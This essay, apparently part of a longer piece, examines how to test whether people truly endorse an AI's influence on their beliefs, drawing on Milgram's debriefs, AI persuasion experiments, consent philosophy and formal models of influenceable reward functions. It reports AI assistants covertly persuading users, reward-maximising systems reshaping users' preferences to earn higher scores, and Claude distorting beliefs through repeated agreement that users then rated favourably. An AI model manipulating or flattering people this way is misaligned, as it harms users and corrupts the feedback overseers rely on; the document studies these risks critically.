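A 1970 experiment supports the idea that the debrief affects approval. Ring, Wallston and Corey used a procedure modelled on Milgram's, with loud noise instead of shocks. Participants who received a full debriefing that validated their behaviour were generally positive about taking part, and those who received none were more negative. This comparison does not separate the comfort of learning the truth from the comfort of being told they had done nothing wrong, but Milgram's report offered both.

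Volunteers could also be glad to have taken part and still object to the deception. Herb Winer, then a young professor at Yale, was furious for days after his session. He came to admire Milgram once he learned the truth, but nearly fifty years later he told Perry that he would never forgive Milgram for putting him through it. Winer could have ticked "glad" without contradicting himself. Perry also reads Milgram's own figures as showing that only about half of the volunteers fully believed the shocks were real. Those who saw through the story had little to forgive, and they can't tell us how it feels to have been deceived.

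The historian Ian Nicholson, whose work Griggs and Whitehead also review, concluded that Milgram deliberately misrepresented his debriefs. The archival evidence for the late debriefing is strong. Perry's evidence of lasting distress is weaker. She could find only a few former volunteers after half a century, and those who agreed to talk to a journalist may have been the ones with the most painful memories of the experiment, so her interviews cannot show how common such distress was.

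### A debrief that took 109 seconds

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues debriefed people about AI persuasion late but honestly in a more recent study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). The 1,506 participants each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

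The researchers later sent participants private messages inviting them to a short paid task that explained the experiment and its results, linked to a balanced overview of the arguments about social media, and asked for comments. The task was completed by 1,469 people, in a median time of 109 seconds, and 839 of them left a comment. The invitations also went to people from the pilot studies, so the 1,469 are not a subset of the 1,506 in the main experiment. Jakesch and colleagues describe the comments as exceptionally positive.

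That is a good sign of how people felt towards the researchers, but weak evidence that they endorsed the influence. The 630 people who left no comment may have been content, bored or annoyed. Those who did comment were giving their opinion of the research, and people can easily admire an experiment without approving of what it did to their views. After less than two minutes of reading, many may not have considered whether they approved of that effect.

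Most of them also had no way of knowing whether the assistant had changed their minds. The difference between 45 and 35 percent means that, on balance, about one person in ten gave a different answer because of it. A participant who read this and concluded that the assistant had changed other people's answers but not hers would usually have been right. Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for people's opinions before they wrote, in case stating an opinion made them stick to it. A tester who accepted that risk could show each participant her own answers from before and after. Some answers would have changed anyway, but the participant would at least be judging an effect the assistant might have had on her.

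### Who should control the debrief

Milgram designed the deception, decided what his volunteers would learn and when, wrote the questions and published the answers. His readers had little chance of noticing the late debriefs. His 1965 documentary showed only volunteers who received the full truth, and his 1974 book said that every subject was at least told that the victim received no "dangerous" shocks. Russell points out that this could be true even if Milgram never told them the shocks were fake.

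Researchers who use deception have an interest in how they describe it. Herrera (2001), in *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'*, thinks volunteers and ethics boards are wise to guard against "false advertising" of its benefits. He also warns against critics demanding more clarity and usefulness than any psychologist could provide. An AI developer has the same interest, and more money at stake. Jakesch and colleagues expect that some companies may choose to sell the persuasive power of their writing assistants, and such a company would have a strong reason to play down that influence.

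Still, nobody can run a good debrief without the developer, because it holds the conversations and the assistant's instructions. Dividing the work would be better. The developer would hand over these records, and an outside tester would choose users at random from all the relevant conversations, including those in which the user took no action. The tester would also write the debrief and the questions before seeing any answers, then publish how many people were invited and how many replied.

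Privacy makes debriefing harder, because a user who asked about her marriage may not want a stranger to read the conversation, even to find out whether the assistant misled her. The developer could pass on the tester's invitation without revealing users' names, and the tester would read only the conversations of people who agreed. Users who agree might differ from those who don't, so the developer should also report the topics and dates of the conversations it withheld.

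Outsiders have interests too. An engineer may sell foundation repairs, and a campaign group may want the assistant to look dangerous. Since no author is certain to be neutral, the tester could have the developer and a critic each write a debrief, check both for accuracy, and decide at random which one each user reads. If 80 percent of users approve of the influence after reading the developer's version and 55 percent after the critic's, approval depends heavily on who wrote the debrief, whereas with figures of 70 and 68 percent the author hardly matters. If half of Milgram's volunteers had received a report by someone like Diana Baumrind, the psychologist who attacked the ethics of his experiments in 1964, we would have a much better idea of how much weight to give their statements that they were glad to have taken part.

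## When to ask

Milgram's volunteers answered his questionnaire between about two and eleven months after their sessions, so his figures combine very different delays. Anyone who tests an AI's influence also has to choose a delay. Five minutes after the conversation, the homeowner remembers the assistant's calculation but doesn't know how the wall will hold up. Three years later she may know, but she will have forgotten most of the calculation and lived with her decision all that time.

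### What else changes during the wait

The wait should change only what she knows, but her belief may also drift back towards where it started without her deciding anything. This *fading* differs from *rejection*, in which she gives up the belief for a reason. Suppose the assistant raises her confidence in the wall from 50 to 90 percent, and six months later it is back at 60, although she has learned nothing new. If a tester asks whether she still agrees with the assistant, she may well say "not really". That sounds like rejection, but the calculation might impress her just as much if she reread it.

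A lasting belief can also mislead the tester. People still believe things a schoolteacher told them thirty years ago because they have had no reason to think about them since. People can't be said to endorse such beliefs until they have reconsidered them.

She may also forget where her belief came from. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that supposedly came from either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy source changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the two sources had about the same effect, apparently because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. A homeowner who thinks she read about old brick in a newspaper can't say whether she approves of the assistant's influence. The tester could show her the transcript, but reading it might persuade her again.

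Acting on a belief gives people a reason to defend it. Knox and Inkster (1968), in *Postdecision dissonance at post time*, asked people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a seven-point scale. Those about to place a $2 bet averaged 3.5, and those who had just placed one averaged 4.8, although they knew no more about the horses. The homeowner has cancelled an engineer's visit and perhaps told her family that the wall is fine. If she still defends the advice three years later, that may be partly because she acted on it.

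Meanwhile, other people and events keep influencing her. A news story about an AI giving dangerous medical advice could turn her against the assistant, even though it has no information about her wall.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

The best-known early result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, and later studies, mostly about politics, have found that persuasive effects faded much more.

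Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with an AI that argued for an assigned position. They compared participants' views with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and in the first of their three experiments they contacted participants again after a month. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, according to PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, and the researchers contacted participants again weeks later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who set an AI against elite debaters, waited the longest before following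 up.

| Study | Topic | Delay | Share of the initial change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Several weeks | About a third |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policy proposals | 5–10 months | About 15% |

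The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it kept shrinking to 40 percent of its size every month, only 1 percent would remain after five months, but the study with the longest delay found about 15 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that moving a follow-up from one week to one month will usually matter more than moving it from six months to seven.

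If people kept an average of 40 percent of their change in belief, it could be that everyone kept 40 percent, or that four in ten kept all of it and the other six kept none. The first pattern looks like fading. The second might mean that people thought it over and reached different conclusions. In either case, the percentages measure what people believe, not whether they approve of how they were influenced.

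In some studies, the effects of AI conversations lasted for weeks, and in one they may have grown. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that AI conversations reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, with effects that persisted for a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reported that conversations lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that an AI could raise it. A tester who asked only which side people were on could miss such a change. Intelligibberish's blog post *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's moral judgements had moved further in the chatbot's direction two weeks later. The experiment had only 53 participants and the account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence that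 effects grow, but it is a reason to look for growth in larger studies.

In most of these experiments, the AI argued its case at length in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared that with something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

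Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues similarly about the 2026 US midterm elections, in which one campaign's chatbots got a reply from only 1.7 percent of the voters they targeted. Timing probably explains little of the difference between the 1-point effect of the covert remarks and the 21-point effect of the open conversation. The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade than that of the covert remarks, which were made in the first few weeks. But even if it shrank to 40 percent of its size within a month, about 8 points would remain.

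The covert group would also be very hard to question later, because the chatbot's net effect was to change only about one answer in a hundred, and people had no single conversation to look back on.

### Separating fading from rejection

Researchers often ask the same people the same question twice. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for an immigration policy. Participants rated the policy immediately and again five weeks later, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* This is efficient, but someone who has told a researcher that she supports a policy may say so again just to be consistent.

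A tester can avoid this by assigning people at random to answer at once, after a month or after six months. At each date, half of them read an accurate expert explanation just before they answer. The tester does the same with people whom the AI never tried to persuade, which makes twelve groups in all. Suppose the AI argues that a certain kind of crack is harmless, and the groups' average confidence in this, out of 100, is as follows:

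| | At once | After a month | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, no new information | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Never persuaded, no new information | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Persuaded, new information | 52 | 47 | 44 |
| Never persuaded, new information | 40 | 40 | 42 |

The AI's effect is the difference in confidence between people it persuaded and people it never tried to persuade. Without new information, the effect is 20 points immediately, 10 after a month and 3 after six months. This decline is mostly fading, although a few people may have looked into the matter themselves. An explanation that gives people new information reduces the immediate effect from 20 points to 12, and this 8-point drop is rejection of the AI's influence. The explanation also lowers confidence by 10 points among people the AI never spoke to, and a tester should not count those 10 points as rejection.

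Without these comparison groups, a tester might find an average score of 70 among people questioned right after the AI persuaded them and 44 among others given the explanation six months later, then report that people had rejected 26 points of influence. In fact, fading accounts for 17 points, the explanation's effect on anybody for 10, and rejection for 1. These total 28, but a general drift towards the belief offsets 2 of them. The corrections by Costello and colleagues are much better evidence of rejection because they came minutes after the persuasion, leaving hardly any time for fading.

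Waiting also makes rejection harder to detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the tester needs about 310 people in each of the four groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the immediate 8-point difference. Detecting the 3-point difference after a month takes about 2,200 per group, and detecting the 1-point difference after six months takes almost 20,000. To find out whether an explanation undoes an AI's influence, the tester should therefore ask while most of that influence remains.

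The tester can study memory and commitment in the same way. Showing the transcript to a randomly chosen half of the persuaded people would reveal how much their approval depends on what they have forgotten. The tester can't randomly assign people to act on a belief, but can randomly choose who gets an immediate chance to act on it, such as an offer to cancel an inspection, and who gets that chance a month later.

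Dropout is a bigger problem at the later dates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost no more than 3.5 percent of participants between assigning them to a group and recording their views afterwards. The main results held when they assumed that those people had not changed their minds. If half of the participants had dropped out by six months, the same assumption would halve the measured effect.

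### Decisions that cannot wait

People often act on what an AI tells them long before anyone could ask for their judgement in hindsight. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. The AI that beat the elite debaters also persuaded people to give away real money.

Votes are an awkward case because an AI's influence on a person can fade after that person has voted. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, people whose AI argued for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose AI argued for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. If a third of such a shift remained some weeks after the election, a survey then would find a difference of about 3 points, but any votes the AI had changed would still count in full.

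A late verdict is more useful when a similar decision is coming up. Poland held the first round of its presidential election on 18 May 2025 and the runoff on 1 June. A voter who discovered between the rounds that an AI had misled her could not change her first vote, but she could use what she had learned when she voted in the runoff.

Surgery raises a further difficulty, because people tend to become happier with choices they cannot undo. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had students in a photography course choose one of their own prints to keep. Students who were not allowed to exchange the print afterwards liked it more than those who were. A knee replacement is far more permanent than a choice of photograph, so a patient who says she is glad she had one may have adjusted in the same way.

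Suppose an AI persuades 100 people to have the operation, and 20 of them would cancel if a surgeon explained what the AI had left out. Nobody explains, all 100 go ahead, and a year later only 5 of those 20 regret it. The other 15 would also have cancelled if they had known the facts, and they might have been equally content without the operation. Their later gladness therefore doesn't show that they were better off not knowing, and it can't make up for the information they lacked when they consented.

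Their answers can still help other people. If a hospital also follows similar patients who declined the operation, the next patient can see how each group fared, and the developer can correct advice that often leads to regret. The patient may also learn how much to trust the assistant's advice about her other knee.

To protect the patient from the first mistake, someone has to ask her before the operation. The debrief and rebuttal tests can be done then, but the outcome test can't. The surgeon can explain what the AI left out and ask whether she still wants to go ahead, then give her a few days to think about it. Asking early also avoids the commitment problem, because she doesn't yet have an operation to defend.

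### Why the date should be fixed in advance

The same advice can pass or fail depending on when the tester asks. Six weeks after a knee replacement, many patients are still in pain, and perhaps 40 percent would endorse the advice to have the operation. After a year, when most can walk comfortably, it might be 85 percent. A developer could publish the later figure and a critic the earlier one, and both would be accurate. A developer that wanted to show its assistant had little influence could also wait several months, by which time most of the effect will probably have faded.

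A developer that surveys users on several dates and reports only the best result is also more likely to report high approval by chance. Suppose exactly half of all users endorse some advice. If the developer surveys 100 of them, there is about a 3 percent chance that 60 or more will endorse it. If it surveys a different 100 on each of six dates, the chance of getting at least one such result rises to about 16 percent.

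The remedy is to publish the date, the questions and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. This is called preregistration. Velez and colleagues preregistered their experiments, as did Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The date should depend on what the tester hopes to learn. If the assistant invented a source, the tester can reveal this the next day, since waiting would only let people forget. For a wall built on clay, the tester should wait until after at least one dry summer, when the ground is most likely to shrink. Developers who use hindsight simulation also choose how many steps of the future to show a rater, and they could announce that number in advance.

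A fixed survey date can turn out badly, for example if a scandal about the developer breaks the day before. An outside tester could be allowed to postpone the survey if they decide before seeing any answers and publish the reason. Planning several survey dates from the start, each with different randomly chosen people, would make one bad week matter less. If 80 percent approve after a month and 45 percent after three years, the tester should publish both figures and find out what people learned in between.

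## Endorsement that the AI has itself shaped

Even if a tester fixes the date in advance, chooses users at random and debriefs them accurately, the AI may still have produced their approval. An assistant that talks with someone for months may change what she values and whom she trusts, as well as what she believes about her wall. She would then judge the assistant by her new values. Philosophers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether later consent can excuse forcing people to do things for their own good.

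### Later consent and the people who cause it

Paternalism means interfering with someone, usually by coercion, for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, suggested that parents could appeal to "future-oriented consent", meaning what a child will come to welcome. He compared this to a wager that the child will one day see the restrictions as wise. Rosemary Carter, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1976), based a general condition for acceptable paternalism on consent. The consent may come after the interference, and it can be enough that the person would consent if someone asked her or gave her further information. Asking whether she would consent given further information is close to a debrief test.

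Critics attacked the idea of subsequent consent so thoroughly that most philosophers came to consider it dead, according to Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009). Donald VanDeVeer imagined a man who misses a plane because hoodlums knock him unconscious. The plane later explodes, and the man is grateful, but the hoodlums still wronged him. Chwang replies that gratitude is not consent. If a prankster throws your bag into a river and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you can be glad of the prank and still demand the price of the bag. Chwang takes consent to mean *not minding*, in the sense that the person gives up her right to complain or seek compensation, whether or not she welcomes what happened. A tester could therefore ask the homeowner whether she has a complaint against the assistant, to separate her view of its conduct from her pleasure at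 the money she saved.

Mind control is a harder problem because a mad scientist could brainwash bystanders into consenting afterwards to whatever he did to them. Parents in a cult do something similar when they restrict their children and teach them beliefs that make the restrictions seem right. Ordinary parents do this too, but few people consider ordinary upbringing brainwashing.

Chwang has two answers. When someone has changed her mind, her opinion before the brainwashing should count for more. When she never had an earlier opinion, as with the children, we have to look at how her consent came about, and brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses her reason. He adds that a brainwasher could also produce consent in advance, and nobody concludes from this that advance consent is worthless.

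This is a good defence of later consent in principle, but it makes later consent much less useful as a test. If a tester must first establish that the influence went through the person's reason, the person's later consent can't help establish it. Chwang also leaves open which ways of producing consent are legitimate. This difficulty hardly arises in his example from John Stuart Mill, in which an officer pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge. Grabbing the man's arm does not change how he thinks about bridges, so his later opinion is still his own. An assistant works by changing what people think, so it is more like the parent than the officer.

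Philosophers still disagree about how much difference later consent makes. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, doubts that earlier or later consent can keep someone's consent valid after she has tried to revoke it. Sun also suspects that different norms govern consent to the use of our bodies and consent to the use of our property. Consent to having one's values changed might also need its own rules.

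### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this worry mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the *Markov decision process*, the usual model of an AI that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the AI takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and a fixed reward function scores the step.

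In their version, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the person also has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how she would score a step. The score is $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, and the AI's action can change both the world and $\theta$. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times, and a developer has to decide which scores count.

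Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob scores each step of conspiracy content at −100 and each step of inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the content at +100 and inaction at −100. The table gives the totals for three steps.

| Whose preferences count | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
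|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | +30 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | +30 |

Only Bob's initial preferences tell the AI to leave him alone. His moment-to-moment preferences favour influence because two steps of enjoyment outweigh one step of objection. His final preferences favour it most of all, because the Bob who objected no longer has a say. Over $H$ steps, the total by his final preferences is

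$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} R_{\theta_H}(s_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, s_k).$$

The symbol $\theta_H$ stands for Bob's state at the end. The AI's actions appear in this formula twice, because Bob scores them and they also help determine his state when he does so. An AI that maximises the total can therefore raise it by acting better or by changing Bob so that he scores its actions higher. As a conspiracy theorist, Bob would have scored three steps of inaction at −300, but if the AI does nothing, he never becomes one and never gives that score.

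A hindsight test that asks only the later person uses the last row, and in a sense ordinary RLHF does too. Carroll and colleagues point out that a rater compares two answers after reading both, when either may already have persuaded her. Such a rating is foresight feedback about the wall, but it comes after the persuasion. Collecting it later adds information about the wall, but it still doesn't show how she would have judged before hearing the argument.

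People can also become easier to please. In another example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the AI has influenced her, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction both before and after, yet an AI that maximises her moment-to-moment scores will keep influencing her to get the scores of 20. A developer who saw only her rising satisfaction scores would not know that she had never wanted the influence.

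Natural Bob could object more strongly if he knew how long the influence would last, so someone might object that the scores in his case were chosen to produce the result. But the conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his scores in reply, and there would be no natural place to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, whose AI trainer can push her to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. While tired, she doesn't want it to, but once energised she wants it to push her even when she is tired again. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's earlier self and Diana's later self, but no general rule based only on the scores can do both. A developer could add more information to the model, such as whether the AI told the truth, but that would bring in a standard other than endorsement.

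### Shorter and longer training horizons

Bob's case suggests that training the AI to look only a step or two ahead could be a simple remedy. Under his moment-to-moment preferences, showing him conspiracy theories for two steps earns a reward of 0 while inaction earns 20, so influencing him earns more than inaction only from the third step. A short horizon also stops the AI from learning any method of influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

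However, a short horizon can hide the harms of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks but later loses readers' trust, so a recommender system optimized only for the next click will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a system optimized over a longer horizon can learn to build habits in its users instead.

The two effects can combine. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better plan for every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and the worse plan for all others. A developer who tested the AI with a horizon of 5 and then deployed one with a horizon of 10 would not see the influence until after deployment.

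It is also not always obvious how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender that picks one video at a time can end up behaving like a system trained over long horizons if it picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session and its developer keeps retraining it on the results. The same could happen with the training signal Anderson and colleagues suggested, a model that predicts from part of a conversation how a user's life will turn out.

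Shortening the horizon doesn't help Bob when his final preferences count, because even over a single step he rates the content +100 if converted and rates inaction +10 if not.

### Good forecasts and changed values

Hindsight simulation corrects a person's mistaken expectations about what will happen. In Liang and colleagues' formulas, the world model's forecast replaces her expectations, but her preferences $\theta^H$ stay the same on both sides of the comparison. This assumption was realistic for their shoppers, who wanted an 8K television before the conversation and still wanted one afterwards.

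In another case, a teacher is deciding whether to leave her job and start a company. By her current values, she rates staying 6 and starting the company 3. Over several weeks, an assistant tells her that people with her personality stagnate in secure jobs, which she cannot check. Afterwards, she rates the company 8 and staying 2. If a world model predicts both careers perfectly, she will stay and rate the result 6 if the assistant leaves her values alone, or start the company and rate the result 8 if it changes them. Training on those ratings rewards the assistant for changing her values, even though the predictions were correct.

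Keeping the conversation out of the world model protects the forecast but not her values, because the simulated person still has that conversation in mind when she rates the outcome. The developer could instead score both futures by her present values, which would give 6 for staying and 3 for the company. That is the right correction if the assistant manipulated her, but it treats her discovery as a mistake if she has learned that she loves running a company.

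A psychologist could at least correct the claim about her personality. If she then went back to her old values, the tester would learn that a false belief had changed them. But after two years she may have employees she cares about. Like the young mother in Harman's example, she could reasonably prefer the life she has while admitting that the argument for it was bad.

### What Claude users said, and how they rated it

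The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and then for signs that this had happened.

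The classifier found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048 percent), and signs that they had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018 percent). Those rates amount to roughly 720 and 270 conversations in this sample.

In one summary of about 50 cases, people came to believe, for instance, that intelligence services were watching them. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most went on believing, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. In the other summary, also of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, relatives or former partners. Unlike the first group, they often regretted it at once and complained that the words were not their own.

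Ratings followed the same pattern. A separate sample covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with signs of an adopted false belief had a higher share of thumbs up than average, while those with signs of a distorted action had a substantially lower share. A developer who used ratings to find bad influence would have caught many of the regretted messages but counted the conversations with false beliefs as successes.

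Part of this contrast comes from how Sharma and colleagues defined the groups. They often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, so someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was happy with it would not have counted, even if it didn't sound like them. They could identify a distorted belief without any regret, for example when someone acted on a false understanding. The study therefore can't show that people regret using Claude's words more often than they regret adopting beliefs from it, but it does show that people can act on a false belief, to their own detriment, and still approve of the assistant that encouraged it.

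The delay was also short. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed any regret that came a month later or that users never came back to report. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The classifiers made mistakes, and the summaries did not always match the conversations they summarized. All the data came from one company's assistant, so rates elsewhere could be quite different.

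Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with something they already suspected, and it rarely invented the beliefs itself. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user built on each agreement. Some users asked whether they were crazy, which is a sensible question and a kind of endorsement test, but they asked the same assistant that had been agreeing with them.

A debrief from someone else might not help either. In the summaries of persecution beliefs, users had come to see everything as confirming the plot, including technical glitches and events at work. Such a user might think a psychiatrist who explained the facts was part of the conspiracy. If the user then repeated that she endorsed what Claude had told her, the test would miss the harm, even though the strength of her endorsement was part of it.

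Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would reinforce this sort of influence. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average for all three kinds of potential distortion. But when the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of worrying replies changed little. The reward model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Using it avoided the bias in the raw ratings but did not correct the problem.

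### Defending an opinion one never gave

People can also come to endorse a view because they think they already held it. Psychologists call it *choice blindness* when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a survey on moral questions. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should not be.

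When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent did not notice at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. They had no reason to deceive anyone, and they sounded as if they had reflected on their arguments.

The effect can last. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had also argued for those answers, much as writing an explanation protected students' beliefs about firefighters.

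Asking the homeowner to explain why she still agrees with the assistant may therefore strengthen the agreement the tester is trying to measure. The tester should record a simple rating before asking for reasons. An assistant with a memory of past conversations could produce the same effect by mistake. If it tells a user that she decided in March to put her career first, when she was only wondering about it, she may find good reasons for the decision and then endorse it sincerely.

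These experiments show that fluent reasons are poor evidence that a view is the person's own. They don't show that people's values are arbitrary, since participants caught about half of the changes in the later study. Christman's requirement that nothing distort a person's reflection would rule out the cases where the change went unnoticed, but a person can't tell by introspection whether she meets it.

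### Choosing another judge

If the AI may have shaped the person answering, a tester can look for someone it has not shaped. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for training an AI when preferences change, and several amount to choosing a different judge.

Another of their examples shows why the choice is difficult. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he knows it would not make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. The table shows what an AI would do for each person if it followed four of the possible judges.

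| Judge | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Push Diana to exercise? | Urge Derek to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later self | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| The earlier self | No | No | Yes |
| The self who never met the AI | No | No | Yes |
| Every version must approve | No | No | No |

None of the rows matches the view that the AI should leave Bob and Derek alone and get Diana off the sofa.

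Letting the earlier self judge protects Bob, and it fits Chwang's view that the opinion from before the brainwashing counts for more. But it would have Derek make himself miserable for an ambition he has given up. It can also preserve a person's mistakes. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later drifts away from those beliefs, an AI that serves his initial preferences will draw him back. A therapy chatbot would encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking if he approved of them when he signed up.

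The earlier self is more useful for judging methods than conclusions. A smoker can decide today whether an assistant may exaggerate the risks to make him quit, and his answer does not depend on whether the exaggeration later works. But he can only rule on methods that he thinks of or that someone describes to him, and an AI may find others.

Carroll and colleagues score the AI's actions by the preferences the person would have had without the AI's influence. Nobody can observe those preferences, but a tester can approximate them with a control group. Suppose the tester randomly gives half of a large group an assistant for six months, then shows everyone the same sample of its conversations. If 80 percent of the people who had the assistant approve of how it behaved, compared with 45 percent of the others, using the assistant has changed how people judge it.

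We can't tell from the 35-point gap which group judges better. People who have studied the violin for six months judge violin teachers differently from people who have never held a violin, and probably better. If we treated the unexposed group as correct, we would count every lesson the assistant taught as a distortion. Even without the AI, Bob might have a cousin who sends him the same conspiracy theories. And more than 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, by the count that Sharma and colleagues cite, so it is getting hard to find adults whom chatbots haven't influenced, either directly or through friends.

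**An idealised self.** A fully informed, calm and impartial Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories. Diana's case is less clear. When energised, she may see what matters to her, or she may have forgotten how it feels to be exhausted. Choosing between these interpretations requires the moral judgement that the ideal observer was meant to supply. An AI could simulate the idealised person, but its developer would have to train it to do so. If that training used the approval of people whom earlier versions had influenced, their approval would shape the ideal too.

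**Every version of the person.** The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge can change the standards they judge by, and wanted them to approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend this to every state $\theta$ that the person could reach. An AI's plan $\pi$ passes only if

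$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by the standards of state $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the plan of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI must choose one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another.

This works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would later prefer whichever career Taylor had chosen. But the future cook, the future teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that either career is better than staying undecided, so the AI may encourage either one.

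The drawback is that any possible version of the person can veto the plan, including one that would exist only if the AI created it. Suppose a parent mistakenly fears vaccines. The AI could give her accurate information, but it could also turn her into a committed opponent of vaccination, and that possible version of her would object to the accurate information. An AI with more ways of changing people therefore creates more possible objectors. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule will often permit only inaction, as it does for Diana.

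A tester could give a veto only to the person as she was before the influence and as she is now. If both approve, the AI at least did not have to change her standards to win her approval. If only the later person approves, the tester should check what the AI said in between for false claims, omissions and pressure. That check would distinguish the converted Bob, if the theories he read were false, from Diana, if her trainer only reminded her that she usually feels better after a run.

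The homeowner would still not be protected if her earlier and later selves agreed. Before the conversation she wanted an expert-sounding answer that would save her money, and three wet summers later she is pleased that she got one. Her values have not changed. Both selves approve because neither knows about the clay, so relying on either one's judgment would not reveal it.
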